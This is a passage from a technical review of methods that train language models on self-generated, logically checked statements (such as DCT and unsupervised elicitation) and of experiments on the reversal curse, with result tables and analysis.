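The transductive setting, in which the method can use the test claims but not their labels before answering, provides a more direct test. In the baseline, the model generates implications and contradictions of each test claim, runs consistency evaluation and outputs the resulting label, without fine-tuning. This gives 77.7%, six points above prompting. The inequality above implies that this procedure can change a "true" to a "false" but never the reverse. It would therefore suit a model that accepts too many claims, as the prompted Llama-2-7B seems to do.

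For transductive DCT, the model first writes up to five related facts for each test claim, and these serve as seeds. Training on the seeds alone gives 84.5%. Adding implications and contradictions lowers this to 80.3% without the double-check, but raises it to 85.5% with it. The spreads are at most half a point, so the drop is the clearest sign in the table that unchecked statements can do harm. In the unsupervised setting, however, the double-check removed nearly half of the statements and made almost no difference to the result.

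The supervised gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The semi-supervised setting, which adds the 20 labelled claims and what the model generated from them to the unsupervised training data, improves on unsupervised DCT by 1.4 points.

### Fewer contradictions, or more rejections?

CREAK also has a contrast set of 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as the two about where Zendaya grew up. Akyürek and colleagues used it to test coherence. They report how often the model labelled both claims true and how often it got both right, as well as its overall accuracy. The remaining outcomes follow by arithmetic:

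| Share of pairs (%) | Both right | Both called true | Both called false | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 36.8 | 34.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| Seeds only | 47.6 | 20.4 | 28.8 | 3.2 |
| Contradictions only | 47.6 | 12.0 | 36.8 | 3.6 |
| Full unsupervised DCT | 49.6 | 19.2 | 27.6 | 3.6 |

Full DCT cuts the share of pairs in which the model accepts both claims from 34.4% to 19.2%, and the seeds-only version again achieves nearly all of this reduction. But while full DCT lowers that share by 15 points, it raises the share in which the model rejects both claims by 9. Much of the apparent gain in coherence is therefore a shift from accepting too much to rejecting too much. The contradictions-only version accepts both claims least often, but it also rejects both most often and gets no more pairs right than the seeds-only version.

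Rejecting both claims is logically consistent, since Zendaya could have grown up in a third country, but one of the two labels is still wrong. The better evidence of progress is that the model got both claims right in 49.6% of pairs, up from 36.8%, and reversed the two labels much less often.

### How much does the double-check catch?

Hand annotation of the fact-checking statements gives a rough estimate of how many valid and invalid statements the double-check discards. Of 100 generated implications and contradictions, 74 were valid. The double-check kept 33, of which 27 were valid, so it discarded 64% of the valid statements (47 of 74) and 77% of the invalid ones (20 of 26).

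The double-check is a weak filter. It raised the share of valid statements from 74% to 82% (the paper also gives the first figure as 76%), but it discarded nearly two thirds of the valid ones. If it had kept 33 statements at random, about 24 would have been valid, only three fewer than among the 33 it actually kept. A difference of that size in a sample of 100 could easily be due to chance.

This is hard to reconcile with the five-point gain in the transductive setting. Perhaps the double-check works better on statements generated from those seeds, or perhaps the invalid statements it removes are the most harmful ones. The annotation covers only the supervised setting, so it isn't enough to tell. Losing a valid statement also does little harm when the model can generate more, but it does more if that statement was the only one that reversed a particular fact.

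*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared two filters for training data made of longer generated texts. One tested whether external documents supported the text, and the other read the model's own beliefs from its internal representations. The internal filter often led to more factual descriptions of new entities after training, even though the text it passed was less factual. This doesn't show that the double-check works, since the double-check prompts the model for a verdict and doesn't use its internal representations. But it suggests that how well training data fit what a model already believes can matter as well as how accurate they are.

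### Coherence without a consistency rule

DCT has an explicit rule about which labels are compatible. An earlier experiment by Betz and Richardson (2022), *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, made models more coherent without such a rule. They invented a small language that can only express rankings of 200 items, such as tennis players by height, and simulated groups of authors who each had a consistent ranking. They then trained small T5 language models from scratch on the simulated authors' texts.

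The resulting models were often inconsistent, because their confidence in a sentence roughly followed the share of authors who believed it. Majority opinions can conflict even when each person's opinions are consistent. If three authors rank three players as A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A.

Betz and Richardson then had each model continue from sentences it strongly believed, and trained it on the best-scoring texts. In one group of models, trained on texts by 15 authors with diverse views, the share of three-way comparisons that broke transitivity fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the original texts had no comparable effect. The generated texts tended to draw conclusions from what came before, including some the model had previously disbelieved. Training on these conclusions changed the model's beliefs. But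 the simulated world had no true ranking, so the experiment can't show whether more coherent models are also more accurate.

In a follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson gave such models a new sentence that contradicted what they had learned. When a fifth of the prompts for self-generated text included the sentence, the models adopted it and adjusted their other beliefs with little loss of consistency. Models trained on the sentence alone also adopted it but became badly incoherent. The argument for using DCT to update a model is similar, though these experiments used a language far simpler than English.

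### Rules from outside

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, take both the facts and the logical rules from an external knowledge base. Their models, called LoCo-LMs, don't have to generate implications or judge whether they follow. For a rule such as "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the model's probabilities for the two statements. Training minimises

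$$-\log\bigl(1 - p_1(1 - p_2)\bigr),$$

where the expression in brackets is the total probability of the three assignments that obey the rule. DCT, by contrast, selects the single best assignment and then trains on its labels as if they were certain.

A sum of this kind would make DCT more likely to reject its seeds. Take a seed with a probability of 0.6 and four implications at 0.9 each. When DCT compares only the best assignments, these implications have no effect. If it summed the probabilities of all consistent assignments, those with a true seed would total 0.394 and those with a false seed 0.4, because a false seed allows every combination of labels for the implications. DCT would then reject the seed even though the model rates each implication as likely to be true.

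The LoCo-LM results also show that a model can satisfy a rule without becoming coherent. After Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on known facts and implications, it satisfied 99% of the implications in the test. But it gave a statement and its negation opposite labels only 1% of the time, compared with 34% before training. A model that answers "true" to everything would produce similar results. Adding rules about negation raised the 1% to 82%, but the model's factual accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.75 with these rules and 0.98 without them. It was 0.27 before training.

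*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be self-consistent and recommends combining a consistency objective with one based on ground truth to prevent trivial solutions. Unsupervised DCT has no ground truth to use. Calling every statement false would satisfy its consistency rule perfectly, and only the truth probabilities, which come from pretraining, count against that solution.

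Someone has to write the external rules, and Calanzone and colleagues assume that these rules are correct. Like DCT, their method multiplies the probabilities of separate facts as if the facts were independent, and they acknowledge that this can bias what the model learns.

### Labels that predict one another

A more recent method makes much less use of logic. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start from a set of unlabelled examples and search for labels that the model finds *mutually predictable*, meaning that it can infer each label from all the others. For examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ in a dataset $D$, their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a high value of

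$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) - I(D),$$

where $I(D)$ counts logical conflicts and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The conflicts are very simple ones, such as calling two different answers to the same question true. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and sometimes keeps others, so that it doesn't get stuck.

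In DCT, the model assesses each statement separately and only logic links them, whereas this method shows the model the other labelled examples when it assesses a new one. A shared concept such as truth can therefore connect statements on unrelated topics. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 90.9% after training on labels found this way, compared with 92.0% after training on the correct labels. On a test of judging which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, it scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% after training on crowdworkers' labels.

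When Wen and colleagues removed the logical term, results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse, but on the comparison of responses the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label. So the logical term mostly served to rule out degenerate answers, and the search relied mainly on mutual predictability to choose labels. These labels also worked better as examples in a prompt than equally accurate labels with random mistakes, which fits the finding about internal filters.

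The method works only for concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, but it was worse at mathematics and coding.

Real tasks may be harder. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested such methods on datasets where something other than truth stood out, where one label was much more common, or where the model could not know the answer. All did significantly worse than on datasets without these problems. DCT could well be vulnerable to the first problem, since its truth probabilities may partly reflect how familiar a claim sounds.

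*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that optimising coherence improves a model if its pretrained probabilities already closely approximate the process that generates the real data. Akyürek and colleagues also prove that DCT improves accuracy under certain assumptions, but only for a simplified version that leaves out consistency evaluation. The Great Wall example does not meet the first paper's condition, because the pretrained probabilities there are wrong in a consistent way.

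## How well models answer reversed questions after training on their own implications

Akyürek and colleagues tested DCT on three sets of reversible facts from Berglund and colleagues' benchmark. DCT helped most with facts about celebrities and their parents, where accuracy on reversed questions rose from 2% to 48%, as reported earlier. On the other two sets, it reached only 11% and 16%.

The *child-to-parent* set covers real celebrities and their parents, such as Jennifer Lawrence and her mother. In the *person-to-description* set, the name comes first in training, so a reversed question gives the description and asks for the name. In the *description-to-person* set, the description comes first, so a reversed question gives the name and asks for the description. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, ignoring punctuation and capitalization.

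Besides plain fine-tuning, Akyürek and colleagues compared DCT with a method from *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023). In that method, a model writes several continuations of a sentence that defines an entity. A teacher copy of the model sees the definition and a continuation. A student copy sees only the continuation and is trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities for every token after the entity's name. Akyürek and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on the continuations worked better on MQuAKE, and they seem to have used this simpler variant for reversal too. The continuations are free text, and the method doesn't ask for implications or check whether the text follows from the definition.

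| Facts | Method | Trained order (%) | Reversed order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-to-parent | Plain fine-tuning | 95.3 | 2.2 |
| | Continuations | 57.3 | 7.1 |
| | DCT | 87.9 | 48.3 |
| Person-to-description | Plain fine-tuning | 83.7 | 3.7 |
| | Continuations | 54.3 | 27.0 |
| | DCT | 81.3 | 10.7 |
| Description-to-person | Plain fine-tuning | 99.7 | 3.0 |
| | Continuations | 99.3 | 1.0 |
| | DCT | 99.7 | 15.7 |

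When questions were asked in the trained order, DCT barely lowered accuracy on the two description sets but lowered it by 7.4 points on the parent questions. That drop is several times what chance in the choice of questions would produce, although Akyürek and colleagues describe the damage to the original questions as not significant.

Training on continuations hurt performance more in the trained order, but it clearly beat DCT at recovering names from descriptions, getting 27.0% right. This may be because free text about a person often repeats the name after mentioning what the person did, which is the order needed to answer a reversed question, whereas DCT's short implications mostly start with the name.

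The description results rest on few facts. Each set has 300 questions, which matches the benchmark's 30 facts with ten test wordings each. DCT's 10.7% is 32 correct answers, about what a model would score if it answered every wording correctly for three facts and none for the other 27. Akyürek and colleagues report no variation between training runs for this experiment, so only the parent result is clearly large enough to rely on.

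### Why the scores don't follow the reversals

If the model could answer a reversed question only after training on the reversed statement, accuracy should roughly follow the share of statements that it reversed. It doesn't:

| Facts | Statements the model reversed (%) | Reversed questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Child-to-parent | 22 | 48.3 |
| Person-to-description | 6 | 10.7 |
| Description-to-person | 43 | 15.7 |

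For the two sets whose answers are names, accuracy is about twice the share of reversals. Repeated sampling could explain this. If the 22% applies to a single list of implications and the model wrote two or three lists for each fact, about half the facts would get at least one reversal.

Partial paraphrases may also have helped. The near-reversal about Sadie Frost's mother leaves out Frost's name, but it trains the model to go from the mother to something about the child. Llama-2's pretraining data probably covered many of these celebrities, and such a hint might be enough for the model to produce the right name. Training on reversals of some facts may also have helped the model reverse others.

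Exact-match scoring probably explains part of the low figure for descriptions. A model gets no credit for a shortened or reworded description, and a generated reversal may well reword the original. But the scoring can't explain all of it, since plain fine-tuning produced 83.7% of the descriptions correctly in the trained order. In that case the model learned from 30 paraphrases of each fact, while it may have seen far fewer reversals, with the description worded differently each time.

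Akyürek and colleagues don't report how many lists the model wrote per fact, which leaves the main question open. They used the training examples as seeds. If that means all 30 paraphrases of every invented fact, and each paraphrase had even an independent 6% chance of producing a reversal, then 84% of the facts would have at least one reversed statement. An accuracy of 10.7% would then be surprisingly low rather than high. Breaking down accuracy by whether the training data contained a fact's reversal would settle this, but the paper doesn't do so.

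### Tests on invented facts

Lampinen and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash only on invented material to rule out help from pretraining. They compared plain fine-tuning, putting the training data in the model's context, and augmented fine-tuning, which adds inferences a model generated from the training data. Unlike DCT, their procedure doesn't have the model check the inferences before training on them.

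All the tests are multiple choice, but the prompt doesn't list the options. The researchers append each candidate answer to the question and count the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. This is easier than DCT's test, because the model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than a few wrong ones, rather than generate it.

On the invented celebrities, augmented fine-tuning did about as well as putting the whole dataset in the model's context, while plain fine-tuning scored near zero. The model scored close to chance before any fine-tuning, which suggests that the dataset was not in its pretraining data.

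The second dataset has 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Each comparison appears in ten training examples with different opening phrases, such as "Did you know that". In the test, the model chooses between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Both options contain the same nonsense words in the same order, so the model has to reverse the relation rather than just recall the pair.

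On this dataset, reading in context had a smaller advantage over plain fine-tuning, and augmented fine-tuning did best. The nonsense words may have made the long prompt harder to use, since accuracy in context also fell considerably on the celebrity dataset when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense.

The third dataset is a real-world hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the nouns, verbs and adjectives. The model learns it from 2,200 short articles written loosely in the style of Wikipedia. The wrong options are hard to rule out because each is true of something else in the hierarchy. For instance, if "gruds are rony" is correct, "gruds are zept" may be a wrong option because another article includes the fact that telk are zept.

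After plain fine-tuning, models answered some reversed questions here correctly, probably with the help of related facts. They did substantially better after augmented fine-tuning, in many cases beating models that read the documents in context. Augmentation also helped with reworded questions in the trained order. The comparison with in-context reading is a little uneven. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only a random eighth of the documents because longer prompts caused interference, so some facts may have been missing, although many appear in more than one document.

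Augmentation also improved a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, on the hierarchy test. This matters for DCT because a small model is worse at using its context. On some parts of the test, Flash-8B did worse with the data in context than after plain fine-tuning. The researchers tested no models outside the Gemini family.

### Why plain fine-tuning scored below chance

The model scored near zero on the celebrities because it tended to answer with names it had seen as answers in training. Those names belonged to celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, while the test covered celebrities whose names had always come before the description.

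A low score may therefore mean that the model has not linked the description to the name, that it tends not to output names it has never had to predict, or both. In their experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Chaudhry and colleagues tried to remove the second problem by adding 120 training examples in which the model had to output a name drawn at random from the dataset's 120 names, with no description. This made each name likely to be a target at least once.

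Plain fine-tuning still failed. Random guessing among the 120 names would find the right one within the 16 allowed attempts about one time in eight, so the model still wasn't choosing evenly among them. But training the model to produce the names was not enough for it to link them to their descriptions.

A reversed statement deals with both problems, since it makes the name a target and puts it after its own description.

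### One sentence at a time

The form of the generated text also affects how much the model learns from it. Lampinen and colleagues tried two ways of splitting a document into training examples. *Independent* splitting, their default, makes each sentence a separate example. *Cumulative* splitting puts the first sentence in the first example, the first two sentences in the second, and so on.

Splitting probably helps for the same reason as leaving the seed out of the training examples, which is that a model learns little from text it can already predict. Suppose a document contains "gruds are a type of abmes" and then "abmes include gruds". The second sentence is the valuable one, but a model that has just read the first can easily predict it. In next-token training, the push on the score of the correct token is proportional to

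$$1 - p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives that token. If the earlier sentence raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.05, about a twentieth of its former size. The model gets very little practice at recalling the reversed fact when the original isn't there to copy from.

Lampinen and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, but it fits their finding that splitting helped consistently only after augmentation. The original documents restate facts less often than the augmented data. Splitting reduced accuracy in the plain fine-tuning baseline for the hierarchy, so they left it out of that baseline. DCT already avoids the problem by training on each implication separately.

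### Reversing text by rule

A computer program can also reverse training text without using a model that understands it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a model on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse. The model still reads from left to right, so the reversed copy makes it predict earlier words from later ones. They describe the reversed text as a second language that the model learns.

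Reversing the order of all the words works badly because it also reverses the names. A model that learns to produce "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" can't reliably turn this into "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". The researchers showed this with artificial facts about pairs of entities with made-up names. After word-by-word reversal, the model answered 95.8% of reversed questions correctly when names had two words, but only 2.0% when they had five. When the program kept each name intact, accuracy was 100% at every name length tested.

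Two versions of the method avoid scrambling names. *Entity-preserving reversal* uses a separate program to find names and keep their words in order. *Random segment reversal* cuts the text into pieces of random length, up to 25 tokens in the main experiments, and reverses the order of the pieces. The cuts change each time the text is used in training, so a name or description will often stay intact.

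In *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) use an assistant language model, Vicuna-13B, to divide each sentence into its smallest meaningful units, such as names or phrases. The model being trained then sees the units in their original order, in reverse or in random order, with a one-third chance of each. Tags mark the reversed and shuffled versions. Vicuna-13B only splits the sentences and does not assess what follows from them.

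Both groups tested 7-billion-parameter Llama models on the invented celebrities:

| Training method | Name from description (%) | Description from name | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | 10.7 | 15.7% | Exact match |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 89.7 | 6.0% | Answer appears in the first 64 tokens |
| Random segment reversal | 99.0 | 70.0% | Answer appears in the first 64 tokens |
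| Semantic-aware permutation | 100.0 | 83.9 BLEU | Exact match for names, overlap for descriptions |

BLEU measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. It gives partial credit, which is why a model with only ordinary training still scored 19.7 on the same descriptions. Because the scoring rules differ, small differences between results are unreliable, but the rules can't explain the gap between 10.7% and 99% on names. On this benchmark, mechanical reversal works far better than DCT with a general prompt.

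The result for real celebrities is similar. Guo and colleagues trained a model on sentences such as "A's father is B". With semantic-aware permutation, it correctly answered about 95% of reversed questions, compared with 2% to 10% after ordinary training, depending on the wording. But the method can reduce accuracy in the trained order. On a set of question–answer instructions, accuracy rose from 3% to 87% on reversed questions and fell from 100% to 90% in the trained order.

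The assistant's cuts matter more for descriptions than for names. In a shorter training run, Guo and colleagues replaced the assistant's units with fixed blocks of five words. Accuracy on names rose from 95.3% to 96.7%, but the score for descriptions fell from 72.1 to 44.0. A long description has to stay in one piece for the model to learn to produce it.

### What a written reversal adds

Reversal by rule has a large advantage over DCT because it covers every sentence, while DCT covers only the facts that the model happens to reverse. Random segment reversal also takes little enough compute for pretraining, since it needs no second model. Golovneva and colleagues doubt that semantic-aware permutation does, because it needs an assistant model to process all the text and depends on how that model divides it.

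Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters and tested whether they could name a celebrity when given the celebrity's parent. An ordinary model gave the right name within ten attempts 3.9% of the time. A model that used the same amount of computation, but spent half its training on reversed text, did so 10.4% of the time. Names were kept intact in a small part of the reversed text. This model averaged 47.6% on nine standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for the ordinary model.

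A reversal written by a model is a normal sentence that states the right relation. Mechanical reversal produces strings such as "birds are eagles", and the model can recognize that these aren't claims about the world only from a marker or, in longer examples, from the odd syntax. Treating them as claims would be what Jeon and colleagues call *over-reversal*.

The relation may matter less than word order, however. Guo and colleagues separated the two by training a model on "A's father is B" and varying the questions. Accuracy was 92% on "Whose child is A?", which changes the relation but keeps A first, and 2% on "B is whose father?", which keeps the relation but puts B first. The model could already convert "father" into "child" at test time and failed only when the order changed. Worked examples showing how to recall the fact and reverse it made almost no difference to accuracy on the reversed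 questions.

That experiment covers a familiar pair of relations. Lampinen and colleagues' nonsense comparisons are a harder test of the relation, because the model has to turn "more dangerous" into "less dangerous" and both answer options name the same two entities. A written reversal states the answer in the form the test uses. Neither Golovneva and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tried their methods on such comparisons.

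Written statements can also pick out a single detail from a long text. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on invented biographies that began with the person's name. After entity-preserving or random segment reversal, the models could name the person at least 97% of the time when given all six biographical details, but almost always failed when given only the date of birth. In the reversed biography, the name comes after all the other details, and the models seem to have learned to associate it with the whole set. A sentence such as "The person born on 3 July 1962 is Tom Cruise" would train the model to produce the name from the date alone.

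### Does the training text give away the answers?

All these methods put the answer to a reversed question in the training text, at a position the model has to predict. This is unsurprising, since Coda-Forno and colleagues found that reversal accuracy falls to zero when training never includes that prediction. But a model may then score highly only because it has memorised a second sentence.

Chaudhry and colleagues make this objection most strongly. On strict reversals in their version of the nonsense hierarchy, augmented fine-tuning beat both plain fine-tuning and a model trained to reason before answering. They attribute the gain mainly to generated text that exactly replicated the test questions, and the gain disappeared on facts that had not been augmented.

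Akyürek and colleagues reply that they deliberately used a general prompt instead of one tailored to this test, which is a good answer to the charge that they wrote the test into the method. Lampinen and colleagues can't give the same answer for their local prompt, because it contains examples of reversals.

The reply doesn't show that DCT's successes are free of the problem, though. A general prompt produces the reversed statement less often than a tailored one, but when it did produce "Karen Lawrence is the mother of Jennifer Lawrence", the model still trained on the answer to the test question.

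Reversed questions about augmented facts are nearly useless for testing whether a fine-tuned model infers new facts from its weights, because in DCT the model makes the inference earlier, while the original fact is in the prompt. The score reflects whether the model wrote a usable reversal without being asked to and then remembered it. No person supplied the reversed statements, so correct answers are still a real result for the procedure as a whole.

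DCT probably does poorly on names because the model writes too few reversed facts. Random segment reversal brought the same base model, Llama-2-7B, to 99% on names once every fact had a reversed copy, so learning a name in the new order is not especially hard. A prompt that produced more reversals would probably close much of the gap. This is less certain for descriptions, where the model wrote the most reversals but still answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly.

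## Whether reversal carries over to facts with no generated implications

Reversing every fact requires generating at least one extra sentence per fact, often with a separate prompt. Reversing only some facts and having the model infer the rest would take far less computation. For example, after training on "Karen Lawrence is the mother of Jennifer Lawrence", a model might also be able to name Mary Davidson's child, Sadie Frost, even though no training sentence goes from Davidson to Frost. If it can't, it has only memorized one more sentence about the Lawrences.

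The DCT results don't settle whether reversal carries over to facts with no generated implications. The model reversed 22% of the statements and answered 48% of the questions correctly. If it wrote one list per parent statement and every reversal led to a correct answer, it must also have answered about 34% of the questions about facts it hadn't reversed (0.22 + 0.78 × 0.34 ≈ 0.48). Carryover could explain that, but so could other factors, such as extra lists or help from pretraining. The same calculation gives only 5% for the person-to-description facts, which are invented and so get no help from pretraining.

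### How far a reversal could carry

An *unaugmented fact* is one whose implications never entered the training data. Reversal would probably carry over most easily to new facts under a trained relation, which can be tested by training the model on reversals of half the "mother" facts and testing it on the other half. A second test uses a new relation, so a model trained on reversed "mother" facts has to reverse statements about, say, who taught whom. A third uses a new dataset, which changes the entities and usually much else. A model could pass the "mother" test by learning something specific to mothers, but success on a new dataset would suggest a general ability to use stored facts backwards. Since a valid reversal changes the relation as well as the order, the model would also have to know the inverse of each new relation.

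Chaudhry and colleagues tested both strict reversals and *non-strict* ones, which a model can also answer by chaining other trained facts. A correct answer to a non-strict reversal may come from forward recall, so only strict reversals can show whether a model has learned to reverse the facts it stores.

### A second dataset without implications

Chaudhry and colleagues ran the most direct test of a new dataset. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two separate structures based on the nonsense hierarchy described earlier. Each structure has 350 categories, made by repeating a tree of seven categories 50 times. The second structure has the same shape as the first but different names. Five of the seven categories in its tree also have a different kind of property, such as an ability instead of an attribute, and their subcategories inherit the change.

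The model learned each structure from 7,140 documents, which were encyclopedia-style articles and some question–answer pairs. The augmented training data also contained inferences that a teacher model had generated with the dataset in its prompt, but only for the first structure. If training on those inferences had taught the model to reverse facts in general, its answers about the second structure should have improved too.

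The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions and training makes rewarded answers more probable. They rewarded correct answers to 974 prompts, all about the first structure. They trained both the plain and the augmented models this way because reinforcement learning can improve factual recall on its own, and it did raise their scores considerably. Without this stage, the comparison with the reasoning model described below would have been unfair to both.

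In the test, the model had to list every valid answer to a question. The main score was

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where precision $P$ is the share of the listed answers that are correct and recall $R$ is the share of the correct answers that the model listed. This is a demanding format, but the score has a weakness. Some of the valid answers stood in the training documents, so a model could get a reasonable $F_1$ without producing the one answer that required a reversal. The researchers therefore also measured recall on the held-out answers alone, and the pattern was similar.

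Augmentation beat plain fine-tuning on strict reversals in the first structure. In the second structure, the augmented model showed no measurable gain over the plain one on strict reversals or anything else. This fits the researchers' view that the gain in the first structure came from generated copies of the test questions.

This is good evidence that reversal doesn't carry over to a new dataset on its own. It is weaker evidence about carryover to more similar facts, because the names and most of the properties changed at once. No version of the experiment added generated implications for half of one structure and tested the other half. The gain on strict reversals was also small to begin with, so the test might well have missed a quarter of that gain carrying over.

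### Searching in the trained direction

Chaudhry and colleagues ran this test mainly to compare augmentation with reasoning at test time. A teacher model first wrote a few example traces of someone thinking aloud, covering only ten prompts for the nonsense structures. The teacher's instructions build in the reversal curse by letting the imagined speaker recall only facts whose subject is the entity they are thinking about. Someone thinking about France can recall that its most famous landmark is the Eiffel Tower, but not that the Eiffel Tower is in France. If the recalled facts don't help, the speaker has to guess other entities and check each one. The instructions also call for occasional false memories, which the speaker then corrects.

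After training on these traces, the model practised with reinforcement learning on the first structure. It did about as well on the second structure as on the first, and much better than the augmented model on the second structure's strict reversals. So the habit of reasoning carried over to a dataset on which the model had never practised it. The model did even better on non-strict reversals, because it could write down several trained facts and connect them.

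However, this approach still needs labels. The researchers gave the teacher the correct answer when it generated each trace, discarded traces that ended in a wrong answer, and used the correct answers to assign rewards during reinforcement learning.

For the invented celebrities, the model searched through recalled names, as described earlier. In one trace, it has to name the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It recalls an architect, a hoverboard racer, a mystery writer, the first person on Mars and many others, describing each and rejecting them in turn. After more than twenty people, it reaches Dominic Mullins, gives the right description and identifies him as the match. It then checks a few more people, including another free-diver who had reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench, before answering.

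The method fails if the model never generates the right name, or if it generates the wrong description for that name. In the same trace, the model attributes the mystery series "Celestial Detective" to two different people. Such errors help keep single-attempt accuracy low, although more attempts raise it. The dataset also contains only 120 names, so a model can try a large share of them. A search like this would be hopeless across all the people in a language model's training data unless something in the question narrowed the candidates.

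### New facts under a trained relation

Learning to reverse a single relation from many examples of it is probably easier than carrying reversal over to a new dataset. Berglund and colleagues included such examples in their training data but, as reported earlier, the examples didn't help. Besides the 60 invented celebrities in the test, the data described 30 others in both orders. The two orders appeared in separate documents, so the model had to learn the pattern from across the dataset.

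Their experiment with instructions gave the model far more help. Of the 1,100 question-answer pairs, 1,000 appeared both as an instruction with the answer first and as a worked example in the normal order. The model saw the other 100 only as instructions. Its accuracy on those 100 was the figure below 7% reported earlier, which the researchers attributed to chance.

Berglund and colleagues describe this as a failure of meta-learning, meaning learning from the data how to learn. In ordinary text, a fact that appears in one order is more likely than a random pairing to appear in the other order too. A good meta-learner would learn this pattern and raise the probability of "the director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" after reading the fact the other way round. These models didn't, even though their pretraining data must have included a vast number of facts in both orders.

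Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *RECALL*. They trained a small eight-layer transformer on three-token sequences, each containing an entity, a relation and a feature, similar to "John kicks ball". The training data included all the forward facts, but the inverse statements ("ball is-kicked-by John") for only half of them. The model scored 0 on the inverse statements for the other half.

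The same experiment tested mechanical reversal, the approach of Golovneva and colleagues. The score rose to 100 when the training data also contained a copy of every fact with its tokens in reverse order ("ball kicks John"), but when only half the facts had such copies, the score on the rest was 0 again. Like a written reversal, mechanical reversal therefore seems to help only with the facts it covers. Nwadike and colleagues go further and call this kind of generalisation unachievable under next-token training, but an experiment on one small model isn't enough to establish that.

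In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) ran the test with the largest share of reversed facts in training. They generated 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities and 20 relations, such as "dax are fiercer than fep", each with an inverse such as "fep are meeker than dax". They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on all 20,000 forward facts and 19,800 of the inverses, so it saw an average of 990 of the 1,000 facts for each relation in both orders. Its accuracy on the 200 missing inverses was close to zero.

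The model had what it needed to reverse the 200 facts. It could state them in the forward direction, even with unfamiliar words around them, and it could reverse a fact given in its context. *Latent learning* takes its title from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty walked past food and water in a maze, then went straight to the food or water once they needed it. The paper argues by analogy that a network learns what its current task requires but often fails to store the rest of an experience in a usable form.

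Word order is only one case of this. In another test from the same study, a model learned thousands of codes, each defined by a list of 40 substitutions. It could recite the definitions, and it could encode a message when the definition was in its context. But it couldn't encode from memory using substitutions that had appeared only in definitions and never in an encoded message.

### Bringing the fact back into context

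In the latent-learning experiment, retrieval let the model answer the 200 missing reversals very well. During both training and testing, the researchers gave it a document containing the forward fact, along with a few irrelevant documents. Irrelevant documents alone didn't help, and neither did a larger training batch, so the gain came from having the right fact in context.

Accuracy with retrieval depended on the ordinary training sequences, an eighth of which showed a fact and its inverse together. The model could learn from these to reverse what it was reading, and without them accuracy with retrieval fell to about 12%. A pretrained model of the type used for DCT should already have this ability, since it reverses facts in its prompt almost perfectly.

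Lampinen and colleagues used what they call oracle retrieval, in which the experimenter supplies the right document. A real system would have to find that document from the reversed question. Retrieval has an advantage over generated implications because nobody has to decide before training which inferences people will ask for, but it doesn't help the model answer when the document is missing.

### Two positive results

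Carryover was zero or close to it in all these experiments, but *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) found more. Qwen2.5-1.5B first memorised 100 invented facts of the form "A [X] B", where A is B's mother and [X] is a new token with no meaning. It was then trained on the reversed form, "B is the child of A", for 50 of the facts. Accuracy on reversed prompts for the other 50 rose from 0 to 26%.

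That is 13 facts out of 50. Accuracy was 1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 100% with the fact in the prompt. More rounds of memorisation in the first phase led to more carryover in the second. The model therefore probably did not just guess from hints in the names, because those hints would have been there however well it had memorised the pairs.

The experiment is small, covering one relation and one model. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in 50 generated tokens, which is enough for several names. It is also unclear whether the ordinary fine-tuning baseline was trained on the same 50 reversals. Even so, the rise from 0 to 26% is hard to dismiss and is the best evidence that training on reversals of some facts can help a model reverse others.

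The second positive result is the *identity bridge* of Ma and colleagues, which uses no reversed facts at all. They took 100 random pairs of real first names and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on three kinds of question and answer. For a couple called Alice and Bob, these were:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (six copies).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

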